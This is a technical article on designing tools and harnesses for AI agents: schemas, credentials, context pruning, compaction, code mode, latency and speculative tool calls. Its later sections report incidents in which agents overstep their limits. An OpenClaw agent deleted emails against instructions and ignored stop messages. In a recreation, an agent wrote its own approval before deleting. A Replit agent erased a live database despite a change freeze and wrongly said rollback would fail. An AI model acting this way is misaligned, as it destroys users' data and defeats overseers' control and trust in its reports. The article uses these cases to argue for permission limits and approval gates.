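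Merging tools did a lot of harm, although one general API tool helped Bechard and colleagues' agents. A merged tool offers the same fixed operations as before, but the model has to learn an unfamiliar way of calling them. SQL, shell commands and common APIs are familiar from training and let the model combine operations freely. A developer who merges narrow tools just to reduce their number gets little of that benefit. Liu and colleagues found that about 100 real tasks per toolset were enough to rank the alternatives fairly reliably for a given model (the correlation with the full test was 0.81).

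### Schemas, descriptions and example calls

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, tested whether a formal schema prevents errors. They gave a very small model, with half a billion parameters, eight software-debugging tasks and a limit of 3 to 12 steps. The tool documentation was either ordinary prose or a schema with the same information. A third version added detailed error messages to the schema, but its averages were the same as for the schema alone. The pilot had 276 scored runs:

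| Average per run | Prose | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed calls | 5.39 | 3.72 |
| Well-formed calls that failed to run | 0.54 | 0 |
| Well-formed calls that were wrong for the task | 0.93 | 3.03 |
| Tasks solved | 0 | 0 |

The pilot suggests that a schema can help a weak model write valid calls. It can't show whether schemas help agents finish their work, because the tasks were too hard for the model, which solved none of them under any condition. The pilot therefore couldn't have detected a benefit to a more capable model. The figures also don't prove that schemas made the model's choices worse, because wrong choices are counted only when the call is correctly formatted.

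The shift from malformed calls to well-formed but wrong ones would still matter for an agent that changes data. The harness rejects a malformed request to close an account but carries out a well-formed request to close the wrong account. Fewer format errors are therefore only weak evidence that an agent has become safer.

A schema can also leave it unclear how to use a tool correctly. Anthropic gives the example of a tool for creating support tickets whose schema requires the due date and customer ID to be text. The model can't tell which date format to use, or whether an ID looks like "12345" or "USR-12345". A stricter schema could settle those two points, but a rule for when a ticket is serious enough to notify a manager would be harder to express in a schema.

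Anthropic's solution is to put one to five sample calls in the tool definition. In its internal tests, this raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90%. Anthropic doesn't report how many calls it tested or give results for simpler tools. The samples use tokens whenever the definition is in the context, so Anthropic recommends them only where the correct use isn't obvious. They would add little to a `close_account` tool that takes a single number.

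Clearer descriptions can help as well. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks up when a scientific work was published. When asked about Newton's law of gravitation, an agent entered "Law of Universal Gravitation", which is not the title of a work. With a description requiring the full title, the agent entered *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica* and got an answer.

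Guo and colleagues trained a small model to make such improvements from a tool's definition alone. With the rewritten descriptions, GPT-4.1 completed 74.9% of requests to a film database with 54 tools, up from 49.5%. On another benchmark, success rose from 33.5% to 44.6% for multi-step requests, but only from 59.2% to 60.7% for single-step ones. The gains were also small on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved most, by a relative 3.8%.

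Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their rewriting model may invent constraints that the tool's server doesn't enforce. If the model wrote in the description of `close_account` that the tool rejects active accounts, an agent might rely on a check that didn't exist.

### Credentials set the limit

A tool's definition influences which calls the model writes, but the code behind the tool and its credentials (the password or access key it uses to log in to other systems) determine what those calls can change. If the shop's SQL tool uses an administrator's login, its description can tell the agent to change only inactive accounts, but the login still allows changes to active ones.

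The shop could instead create a login that can read the accounts table and change only its status column. The database would then reject any attempt to delete the table or change an email address. The agent could still close all 50,000 accounts by mistake, since this login can change the status in every row. Some databases, including PostgreSQL, can also restrict a login to rows that meet a condition, such as two years of inactivity. With that restriction, a statement missing its `WHERE` condition would close only the 40 inactive accounts.

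Malik and colleagues compare a shell command that uses an administrator's database login with an MCP tool that can only read. They conclude that agents need MCP to access production data, but most of the difference in their example comes from the permissions. A shell command with a read-only login could not delete the data either. A separate server does have one advantage, which is that it can hide the password from the agent. An agent with a shell can often read passwords stored in files or settings on the same machine and use them for something else.

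Filters on the text of a query provide weaker protection. *AgentNLQ* (2026), a system that turns questions into SQL, blocks statements such as `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE` and `DROP`. This will catch most accidents, but in some databases a `SELECT` statement can call a stored function that changes data, and a filter that checks only for forbidden statements would let it through. A login without permission to run that function would prevent the call.

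Narrow tools also offer little protection if the agent has a general one with broader permissions. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) found that a coding agent could bring about 537 of 599 tested outcomes, and that restricting its file-editing tool but leaving its shell in place removed none of them. A mode of another agent that removed the shell left only 76.

For the account-closing job, the shop could therefore combine a general SQL tool for reading with a narrow `close_account` tool for writing. The SQL tool would have a read-only login, and `close_account` would have a separate login that the agent never sees. The agent could then investigate freely, but could close an account only through `close_account` and its checks. If both tools shared an administrator's login, one careless SQL statement could bypass those checks.

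## How can tool results be kept from filling the context?

Tool results pile up over a long task, and the harness resends all of them at every step. Suppose an agent has 6,000 tokens of instructions and tool definitions and makes 30 calls, and each call with its result adds 2,000 tokens. The context ends at 66,000 tokens, but the model processes about 1.1 million input tokens over the whole task, because it reads the earliest results some 30 times. In general, *n* calls that each add *r* tokens to a fixed text of *F* tokens require

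total input = (*n* + 1)*F* + *r* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. Sixty calls would take about 4 million tokens, 3.6 times as many as thirty.

### Shorter results

The simplest remedy is a tool that returns less. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test inbox of 460 emails for an agent to tidy. The listing tool returned the full text of up to 25 emails per call, so reading the whole inbox took about 157,000 tokens, or 340 per email. A tool that returned only the sender, subject and date might need 40 tokens per email, or about 18,000 in total. The agent could then open the emails it was unsure about one by one. This takes extra calls, and an agent that sees only subject lines will misjudge some emails.

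### Pruning old results

Pruning removes old tool results from the conversation. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that does this once the context passes a threshold the developer sets. Some versions keep the tool's name and arguments, so the agent still has a record of the call.

Pruning saves tokens but can raise the price, because it interferes with caching. If the harness removes one old result at every step, everything after the gap has to go through the model again at full price. These are the figures for the 30-call example at the Claude Opus 5.5 prices given earlier, leaving out output tokens:

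| | Full history | Last five results only |
|---|---|---|
| Context at the last step | 66,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
| Input tokens over the task | 1,116,000 | 466,000 |
| Price without caching | $4.46 | $1.86 |
| Price with caching | $0.54 | $1.12 |

With caching, pruning at every step doubles the price. Removing many results at once, and rarely, avoids most of this.

Pruning can also make an agent more accurate. Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues (2026), in *Less Context, Better Agents*, tested it at Microsoft on an agent that enters hotel bills in Dynamics 365, the company's business software. The agent had to split each bill into 4 to 23 lines, with the right category and amount for each, until exactly $0.00 remained. Each response from Dynamics took 500 to 3,000 tokens, much of it irrelevant details about the form. GPT-5 did the work, and a second model played the user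 and answered its questions. Each setup processed the same 50 bills five times:

| What the agent kept | Bills completed | Tokens | Time for 50 bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 71.0% | 1,480,996 | 14.56 hours |
| Last five calls and results | 79.0% | 535,274 | 5.39 hours |
| Last five, plus a short summary of earlier ones | 91.6% | 553,374 | 5.79 hours |

Lodha and colleagues present the token counts as totals for all 50 bills. That would be about 50 output tokens per bill, too few to enter even four lines, so the counts are probably averages per bill. The ratios between the setups are the same either way.

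The failures help explain the gains. With the full history, 34 of the 73 failures occurred because the agent acted on an outdated copy of the form, for example by entering a room charge that was already there. Pruning reduced these errors to 6, but the agent stopped too early in 18 cases instead of 9, because it could no longer see how much of the bill remained. With the summary, which listed the forms the agent had opened and the lines it had added, early stops fell to 3.

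Keeping ten results instead of five, without a summary, raised completion by only one point and used 53% more tokens. The three setups ranked in the same order for travel bills and for meals and gifts, and also with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 88.0%, 92.0% and 94.5% of the hotel bills. Pruning cut Claude's tokens by 39%, but the time rose from 6.2 hours to 10.7. Lodha and colleagues don't explain the slowdown. Lost caching may be the cause, though GPT-5 became much faster under the same policy.

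All these tasks involve filling in a form, where each new result makes the previous one obsolete. But an agent that compares ten contracts needs the first as much as the last, so it would probably lose accuracy if it kept only five results in context.

### Compaction

Compaction replaces the older conversation, including the user's messages, with a summary. The harness has a model write the summary when the context nears its limit, then continues from it. Anthropic's *Compaction* recommends it for long chats and for tasks whose tool use may not fit in the context window.

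Newer models seem to finish their work just as well after compaction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran agents on long tasks such as replicating a research paper or rebuilding a program. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on replicating research papers when compaction began at the lowest threshold, and about 0.60 when it began at 260,000 tokens or more.

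No other method beat the default, in which the agent's own model writes the summary. Having a smaller model write it lowered GPT-5.4's score on the papers from 0.59 to 0.43 but made no clear difference to Claude Opus 4.6's. The study covered only a few tasks per benchmark, with two runs each.

Salle and colleagues argue that such benchmarks make compaction look better than it is, because the goal in them is fixed and the agent can reread its work in files. A support agent can also look up an order again, but not something that a customer said only in the chat.

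### Code mode and the travel budget

In code mode, the agent writes a script that calls the tools, and only the script's output enters the context. Anthropic, which calls its version programmatic tool calling, gives the example of a manager who asks which members of a 20-person team exceeded their third-quarter travel budget. The agent has tools to list the team, return one person's expenses and look up the budget for a job level.

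With ordinary calls, the agent requests each person's expenses separately and receives 50 to 100 items each time. All of them enter the context, and the model has to add them up itself. In code mode, it writes a script like this simplified one:

```
for person in get_team_members("engineering"):
    limit = get_budget_by_level(person["level"])["travel_limit"]
    spent = sum(x["amount"] for x in get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3"))
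    if spent > limit:
        print(person["name"], spent, limit)
```

The script runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment for executing code, and pauses whenever it needs a tool result. Only the two or three names that the script prints, about 1 KB of text, enter the model's context. Anthropic puts the raw data at more than 50 KB in one place and 200 KB in another. The model also makes one pass to write the script instead of about 20 passes to request the expenses.

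Anthropic has not published token counts for this example. On a set of complex research tasks, code mode reduced average token use by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information, and from 46.5% to 51.2% on a benchmark that Anthropic calls GIA. Code mode adds little for a single lookup and is a poor choice when the model needs to judge the intermediate results itself.

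Older models are less likely to benefit from code mode. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared it with ordinary calls on 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Code mode matched or beat ordinary calls for 11 of 14 models, including all five from Anthropic, but did worse for the other three, all older GPT models. Its advantage reached 18.8 points on tasks that needed at least 12 calls in sequence and disappeared on short tasks.

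### Code mode and routers in the gateway study

*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested whether code mode works better with a router, a small model that picks the tools before the agent starts. Rai preregistered the hypotheses and analysis before the final runs. The agents worked with 12 imitation servers offering 42 tools for jobs such as billing and inventory. Software checked what the agents had changed on the servers.

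Three open-weight models each attempted 119 tasks in five configurations, for a total of 1,785 runs. With plain MCP, the agent saw all the tool definitions and made ordinary calls. With a router, it made ordinary calls to the few tools the router had picked. In code mode, it searched for tools and wrote scripts. In the fourth configuration, the router picked the tools and the agent wrote scripts. The fifth gave the agent the correct list of tools outright, as a reference point.

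| Agent | Configuration | Success | Tokens per task | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Plain MCP | 85.7% | 26,602 | 4.9 s |
| | Router | 82.4% | 15,099 | 5.0 s |
| | Code mode | 99.2% | 4,362 | 3.6 s |
| | Router and code mode | 98.3% | 5,703 | 4.7 s |
| Gemma-4-26B | Plain MCP | 86.6% | 16,779 | 5.7 s |
| | Router | 86.6% | 10,439 | 7.0 s |
| | Code mode | 89.1% | 5,112 | 6.4 s |
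| | Router and code mode | 93.3% | 3,921 | 8.1 s |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Plain MCP | 36.1% | 74,608 | 6.2 s |
| | Router | 56.3% | 35,547 | 6.1 s |
| | Code mode | 55.5% | 7,553 | 4.6 s |
| | Router and code mode | 67.2% | 9,867 | 5.3 s |

Code mode used 70% to 90% fewer tokens than plain MCP. On a combined score for success, tokens and delay, it was clearly better for Qwen and Nemotron, but the result for Gemma was inconclusive. A few runs were very slow, which the median doesn't show. One of Gemma's scripts took 890 seconds, which helped raise its average delay in code mode to 20.9 seconds. The mock tools returned results instantly, so the delays exclude time spent waiting for real servers.

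The 119 tasks came from 21 templates, so many were variations on the same problem and provide less evidence than 119 unrelated tasks would. When Rai repeated the analysis with whole templates as the unit, two of the six significant results were no longer significant, but code mode's advantage over plain MCP for Qwen and Nemotron remained.

Success in code mode depended heavily on whether the agent knew what each tool returns. A script that adds up expenses, for example, has to name the field that holds the amount, but the model writes the script before it has seen any results. Rai added a short description of each tool's output, such as its fields and whether it is a list. The descriptions raised success in code mode from 97.5% to 99.2% for Qwen, from 66.4% to 89.1% for Gemma and from 16.0% to 55.5% for Nemotron. Without the descriptions, Gemma and Nemotron would have done better with plain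 MCP. Rai wrote the descriptions by hand and refined them on practice tasks, so automatically generated ones might help less. Anthropic also advises developers to document what their tools return.

Rai doubled the sample to 238 tasks, drawn from the same 21 templates, but still could not confirm that adding a router to code mode helps. With the router, success rose from 87.8% to 94.5% for Gemma and from 52.9% to 67.6% for Nemotron, but fell from 99.6% to 98.3% for Qwen. None of the differences in the combined score was statistically significant. A router may well help weaker models, but Qwen had almost no room to improve, and the router made it about 1.4 seconds slower.

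When a router misses a tool, the agent's requests for more tools also need a limit. In an exploratory test with Qwen, ten tasks and 2,000 tools, the search that supplied the router's candidates often missed tools that the task needed. The agent could then request more tools without limit, and each request added long definitions to the context. Some tasks reached 23 calls and 900,000 tokens. The average task took 223 seconds and 370,000 tokens, and only four of the ten succeeded. Rai then had the agent first retry in code mode with the full catalog, and then request more tools at most twice. This cut the averages to 16 seconds and about 34,000 tokens, and nine tasks succeeded. Code mode without a router also completed nine tasks, with averages of 6 seconds and 14,000 tokens.

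### Scripts that change data

Code mode saves tokens by hiding intermediate results from the model, which is a problem when the script changes data. Suppose the shop's agent writes a script that lists the inactive accounts and closes each one. If the listing tool ignores the date filter and returns all 50,000 accounts, the script will try to close them all before the model sees anything. With separate calls, the model would have a chance to notice the mistake before closing any accounts. If the script crashes halfway, it may print only an error message, and the model won't know which accounts the script has already closed.

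The harness can still check each call if the script reaches the tools through it. In Anthropic's version, the developer's system receives every call from a script as a separate request, with a field showing that it came from code. The shop could reject any account that fails its rules, or stop the script after 50 closures. Scripts can use only the tools that the developer has opted in, and Anthropic suggests choosing tools that can run in parallel or are safe to repeat. As with a shell, these limits fail if the script can read a stored password and reach the network itself.

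For the account-closing job, the shop could give scripts the same read-only access as its SQL tool. A script would find the 40 accounts and print their numbers, and the agent would pass those numbers to `close_account` in one ordinary call. This uses few tokens and lets the model, the harness or a person check the list before anything changes.

### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

Compaction can make an agent unsafe by dropping an instruction. The best-known case involves Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026, Yue asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until told. The agent began deleting emails. A screenshot that Willison (2026) describes shows it running deletion commands on old emails while Yue wrote "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW". Yue had to run to the computer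 that hosted the agent and shut it down.

Yue blamed compaction, saying that the same routine had worked on a small test inbox but the real one was big enough to trigger compaction, and "it lost my original instruction". This is her own account, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to her. When another user suggested that instructions to be proactive might have contributed, Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something. "That's the part I haven't figured out yet," she wrote, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

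Compaction was probably part of the cause, but the posts don't include the summary, so they don't show whether it left out the instruction. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored new messages telling it to stop. Perhaps those messages waited in a queue until it finished its current run. It is also unclear how many emails the agent deleted. Windows Central reports hundreds, while a conference speaker quoted in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) said it had deleted the entire inbox.

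OpenClaw tries to prevent this kind of loss by prompting the agent to save lasting notes to a file shortly before compaction, according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which reports experiments with OpenClaw agents. An instruction survives this way only if the model writes it down, and the paper describes the agents' memory as "fairly unreliable" in practice.

Wang and colleagues used their test inbox to recreate the case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They told the agent to suggest deletions but not make any, and compacted the context when it reached 100,000 tokens. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 afterwards. In 75 of those 100 sessions the summary had left out the rule, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them. It also did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the rule. These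 rates are uncertain because the 100 sessions came from 20 summaries, each continued five times. The experiment shows that compaction can cause such a deletion, but not that it did so in Yue's case.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

Summaries tend to keep what an agent needs to finish its task, but they can lose the limits on how it may do so. Salle and colleagues checked whether 269 user requirements from 44 real coding sessions survived the next summary. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Task scores won't reveal this loss, because an agent can finish the task while breaking the user's rules.

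The summaries in those coding sessions kept 81% of all requirements, while those in Wang and colleagues' main tests kept 17%. The main tests mostly used small open-weight models, which typically compressed 100,000 tokens to fewer than 1,000.

Pruning only tool results avoids much of the problem because the user's messages stay in place, but it would still remove a policy that the agent had read through a tool.

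If the harness must summarize everything, it can store the rules separately and add them back word for word. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested this on seven models, using rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. With the rule in the context, no model broke it, even when a later request called for doing so. After compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs. Putting the rule back after each compaction took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero. In a smaller test, compaction didn't increase violations when the rule was in the system message, which contains the operator's instructions and which many harnesses don't summarize. Chen deliberately used very short summaries, and longer ones led to fewer violations.

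Users often state rules in passing, so the harness first has to recognize them. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any lasting rule to a separate list, which the harness attached to the summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of the rules, depending on the type of conversation. It did worst on rules about which actions the agent may take, missing about 12% of them. One such rule is to show an email before sending it. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) describes a similar method and notes that it can also fail when the stored rules outgrow the space set aside for them.

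An agent may also ignore a rule that is in its context. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of those sessions, it wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. Their delete tool ran every call it received. An approval gate in the harness would have held those calls regardless of what the summary contained.

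## Where does the time go, and which ways of saving it are safe?

A customer who asks the shop for a refund waits while the model writes and while the tools run. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TomasuLLM*, divide a run into turns, each consisting of one model pass and the tool calls it requests. The delay is then approximately

total delay = Σ*ᵢ* (model time in turn *i* + time of the slowest tool call in turn *i*)

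The harness can run all the calls in a turn at once, so together they take only as long as the slowest one. The model can't start the next turn until it has every result.

The formula leaves out the time before the first turn. In the coding tasks in *AgentCgroup* (2026), starting the agent and its container (the isolated environment it works in) took 31% to 48% of the total time. Waiting for a person's approval also adds to the delay.

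### A late delivery in five turns

Suppose a customer complains that order 1182 arrived late. The agent looks up the order (0.5 seconds), the courier's tracking record (6 seconds) and the payment (1 second), then issues a refund (1 second) and writes an answer. The tool times are invented. Each model pass takes 4 seconds, close to the median of 4.23 seconds that *Held While Waiting* (2026) reports for Claude Haiku 4.5.

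| | One call per turn | All three lookups in one turn | Order and payment first, then tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model passes | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Model time | 20 s | 12 s | 16 s |
| Tool time | 8.5 s | 7 s | 8 s |
| Total delay | 28.5 s | 19 s | 24 s |

Running the lookups in parallel saves 9.5 seconds, 8 from making two fewer model passes and 1.5 from overlapping the tools. The last column applies if the courier lookup requires a tracking number, which the agent has to read from the order first.

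The refund has to wait for the lookups in every version, because the agent uses their results to decide whether to pay it. If the agent requested the refund in the same turn as the lookups, the harness could pay the customer before the agent saw an earlier refund in the payment record.

### Does tool time dominate?

*SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) measured the fraction of an agent's time spent on tools on three benchmarks. If that fraction is *f*, hiding all the tool time would make the agent at most 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast.

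| Benchmark | Tools | Share of time | Greatest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench | Simulated customer-service databases | 16% | 1.19× |
| GAIA | Web search | 19% | 1.23× |
| BrowseComp | Web search and page browsing | 37% | 1.58× |

The tau2-bench figure depends on a choice by the researchers, who made each simulated tool take at least two seconds.

These shares contradict the claim Bai and colleagues use them to support, that tool latency "dominates agent wall time". Even on BrowseComp, the model spent 57% of the time writing its reasoning and calls. Speeding up the model also helped more than any change they made to the tools. A standard technique for generating text faster cut the median time on GAIA from 50.5 seconds to 34.7 before they added their own method.

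In other measurements, the split between model time and tool time varies with the work. The model took 71% to 98% of the time on the benchmarks in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026). But in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), tools took 62% of the time when agents answered questions by searching a local document collection. Chang, Zhou and colleagues found in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) that tools and their environments took at least as much time as the model in five of ten applications. Their share reached 90% for an agent that ran machine-learning experiments. Developers therefore have to measure their own agent before deciding what to speed up.

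### Why averages mislead

On BrowseComp, the median tool delay was 1.19 seconds, the mean was 8.92 seconds and the 95th percentile was 70 seconds. Tools took less than 2 seconds in 83% of turns, so the mean is a poor guide to the usual wait. Those turns contribute at most 1.2 seconds to the mean, so the other 17% of turns account for at least 86% of all tool time.

The median delay doesn't show how slow the slowest calls are, and a long run will probably include one of them. If delays are independent, a run with ten calls has a 40% chance of including at least one that takes longer than 70 seconds. Halving the usual delay would save about half a second per call, while a time limit on slow pages could save a minute. It is harmless for the agent to give up on a web page, but if it gives up on a slow refund, it won't know whether the shop has paid.

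Records of everyday coding work show the same pattern. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 432,510 tool calls that 43 developers made through Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Tools took 59.8% of the total response time, but the median request involved 28.8 seconds of model time and 0.3 seconds of tool time. The 4% of calls that lasted longer than a minute took up 85% of tool time. Some of those calls were waiting for a person's answer or approval, or for another agent, so faster tools would not have shortened them.

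Model time depends mostly on how much the model writes, but a long context also slows generation. Codex's median speed was about 43 tokens per second with 12,000 to 23,000 tokens of context, but about 29 with around 185,000. Shorter tool lists and code mode can therefore save time as well as tokens, as the earlier tests found.

### Few calls can run in parallel

Agents rarely have several tool calls they can run at once. Bai and colleagues estimate that 15% to 25% of calls on GAIA and SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, could run in parallel with the previous call. The developers' coding agents averaged 1.2 calls per turn.

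The savings are even smaller when the slow calls depend on each other. Yu and colleagues examined 212 runs of SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long programming jobs. The average run spent 9,315 seconds on tools, and running calls in parallel saved 54 seconds, or 0.6%. The agents made 266 calls in 242 turns, so combining calls also avoided about two dozen model passes. The 54 seconds don't include the time saved by avoiding those passes.

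Parallel reads are generally safe, but parallel writes to the same record can conflict, and the model can't react to one before the other runs. A harness can run the reads in a turn together and the writes one at a time.

Reusing earlier results also saves time on reads. Chang and colleagues found that 27% of the distinct queries in a production search application recurred and accounted for 67.3% of its search calls. Storing results cut total search time by 19.3%. The shop could store its returns policy this way, but a stored payment record could omit a refund that a colleague has just made.

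### Starting a call before the model asks for it

Speculative execution can shorten the wait between turns. The harness predicts the model's next call and starts it while the model is still writing, so the result is ready sooner if the prediction is right. If it is wrong, the harness discards the result and runs the correct call as usual.

Nichols, Jekel and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls*, use a small, fast model to make the guess. Suppose the main model takes *G* seconds to write a call, the small model takes *g* seconds to guess it, and the tool takes *T* seconds. A turn normally takes *G* + *T*. If a fraction *α* of guesses are right, the average becomes

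*α* × max(*G*, *g* + *T*) + (1 − *α*)(*G* + *T*)

For the courier lookup, *G* is 4 seconds and *T* is 6. If guessing takes half a second, a correct guess shortens the turn from 10 seconds to 6.5. If 80% of guesses are right, the average turn takes 7.2 seconds. The speedup is always below two, because a correct guess can save at most the shorter of the two waits. It is greatest when the model and the tool take about equally long.

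In tests with simulated tool delays averaging 0.5 to 3 seconds, this method saved 6% to 21% of the time. With GPT-5 as the main model and GPT-5 nano as the guesser, one guess per turn saved almost 10% of the time and raised the cost by about 4%. Nine guesses saved only slightly more time but raised the cost by 25% to 30%.

In SPORK, the harness copies the conversation shortly after the model starts reasoning and forces the same model to write a tool call immediately in the copy, so it needs no second model. On GAIA, Qwen3-32B chose the right tool this early 98.3% of the time, but got all the arguments right only 7.6% of the time. After 80% of the reasoning, it got the arguments right 61% of the time, but there was less time left to save.

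SPORK therefore repeats the guess as the reasoning grows, and starts the tool only when the model gives each part of the tool's name a probability of at least 90%. The harness uses the result only if the name and every argument match the call the model finally writes. With all its parts switched on, SPORK cut the median time on GAIA by 10%, from 34.7 seconds to 31.2, and the p95 by 18%, from 131.9 seconds to 108.1. Accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point.

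Most guesses are wasted. In the GAIA tests of this threshold, 2,124 guesses produced 101 usable results, although the threshold stopped most of the bad guesses before they started a tool. On tau2-bench, SPORK without the threshold ran 154 unneeded tool calls over 155 tasks. A smaller model used for guessing ran 317. SPORK also made agents slower when the model didn't reason before its calls, because the model finished writing its own call before the guess was ready.

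### Why a wrong guess about a refund is different

A wrong lookup usually does little harm, though the shop may pay for an unneeded search and the search company still receives the query. But discarding the result of a wrong refund doesn't recover the $60. SPORK therefore starts only tools listed as read-only, and Nichols and colleagues restrict their method to cheap tools that change nothing.

In a simulation in *SPECMEM* (2026), a high confidence threshold reduced the harm from wrong guesses but still let some harmful calls run. Holding back every tool with a declared irreversible side effect prevented all harmful calls. In each series of 400 calls, this rule delayed about 41 correct guesses and still let about 214 safe calls start early. The rule works by definition if the declarations are correct, but, like MCP's hints, they may be wrong.

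A harness can start some changes early if it keeps them separate until the model confirms them. TomasuLLM does this for coding agents. A small model predicts the next call and a larger one predicts its result, so the system can guess several calls ahead. Each predicted call runs in a private copy of the agent's files. When the main model reaches that point, the harness checks that the model requested the same call, that the files the call read haven't changed, and that the result and the changes are still valid. The harness applies the changes to the real files only if these checks pass, in the order in which the main model requested the calls.

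Yu and colleagues report that TomasuLLM gave average speedups of 1.31× on SWE-bench Verified, 1.35× on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 1.27× on SWE-Marathon. On SWE-Marathon, the average speedup was 1.07× for tasks that spent less than 15% of their time on tools and 1.60× for those above 40%. One task reached 2.07×, which is possible because TomasuLLM can look more than one call ahead. A simpler method that started only the next call, and only if it had no side effects, reached 1.16× on the same benchmark. Starting only reads early therefore provided a good part of the gain, with no need to undo changes.

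The harness accepted 42% of the predicted calls. The predictions used 90% as much GPU time as the main model, and processor time in the isolated copies rose by 56%. That hardware could have served almost one more agent, so the method makes sense mainly when somebody is waiting for a particular result.

An audit of 4,010 checks found no result that the harness had wrongly accepted, and the harness caught all 20 faults that the researchers planted. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.075%, or about one in 1,300. Agents solved 41.7% of the SWE-bench tasks both with and without TomasuLLM.

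These safeguards work because the harness can copy files and throw the copies away. It can't do that with a payment or an email, so TomasuLLM never starts such calls early. *AOSpec* (2026) also runs no call early if its sandbox can't contain the effects. The shop could still prepare a refund early by looking up the order and calculating the amount, as long as it sends no money until the model has made the actual call and the call has passed the shop's checks.

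### Amazon's tested tools

An agent can also save time by not solving the same problem twice. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon agent that diagnoses alarms at a warehouse's loading dock, such as an idle robot. It follows a written procedure with 44 checks, including whether a conveyor is blocked. A second agent originally wrote new code for every check, often taking 10 to 20 model passes, although the code was nearly the same each time.

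Amazon turned each check into a tool before the agent needed it. A model wrote a program for each check, using the written instructions and a record of an agent carrying out the check on live data. The system tested the program on cases with known answers and let the model correct it up to three times. The agent now calls these tools and writes its own code only if a tool is missing or fails.

In production, the median delay fell by 42% and the number of tokens written per alarm fell by 58%, from 14,998 to 6,225. The tools return such short answers that the main agent can call them without the second agent. In an offline test with the model held fixed, removing the second agent cut the median delay by a further 62% and the delay of the slowest 1% of alarms by 30%. The two reductions come from different models, so multiplying them would not give a reliable total. Amazon published only relative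 delays.

The agent also became more accurate. On 1,500 past alarms, accuracy rose from 97.2% to 98.2% with Qwen3 32B and from 98.3% to 99.2% with GLM-4.5-Air, which cut errors by 36% and 53%. With direct calls, GLM-4.5-Air reached 99.3%. The tools removed two kinds of error that the code-writing agent had sometimes made: using a similar but wrong measurement, and incorrectly reporting a correct conclusion.

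Making all 44 tools took about 800,000 tokens. The system saves almost 8,800 tokens per alarm, so it had saved as many as it used after about 90 alarms, and it has since handled more than 5,000.

A tested tool can still be wrong, and it will then be wrong in the same way every time. Two of the 44 tools failed some of their final test cases. After deployment, one data source began reporting 75% as 0.75 instead of 75, which could have made a tool misjudge every alarm that depended on that number. A monitoring agent detected the change in the tool's logs. People still review each new version of a tool before it goes live, and Amazon has tried the method on only this one job.

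The shop could build a similar tool that reads the order, the tracking record and the payment, and returns whether the shop's policy allows a refund. The tool's code would send the tracking number to the courier without another model pass, so the late-delivery request would take 19.5 seconds instead of 24. The tool would only read data, and the refund would remain a separate call that the shop could check.

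## How have tool calls caused serious damage, and how often?

An agent with access to servers or files can do far more damage with one call than a mistaken refund that costs the shop $60. Since July 2025, agents have deleted live company databases, a software project and a professor's lecture notes. The people who lost the data usually give the fullest accounts because they can see which commands the agent ran, but they are the only source for some details.

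The first case to attract wide attention involved Replit, whose agent builds and hosts web applications. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was using it to build an app. Lemkin wrote on X that the agent had instructions to make no more changes without permission. But it had write access to the live database and ran a command that erased records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrote that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

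### The missing state file at DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev manages the course platform at DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses in data engineering. He describes dropping its production database in February 2026 in a post on the blog alexeyondata, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

Grigorev wanted to move a second website to Amazon's cloud, AWS, and had Claude Code do it with Terraform. Terraform creates and deletes servers, databases and networks to match a written description, and lists the ones it manages in a state file. Claude advised keeping the new site separate from the course platform, but Grigorev put both in one setup to save $5 to $10 a month.

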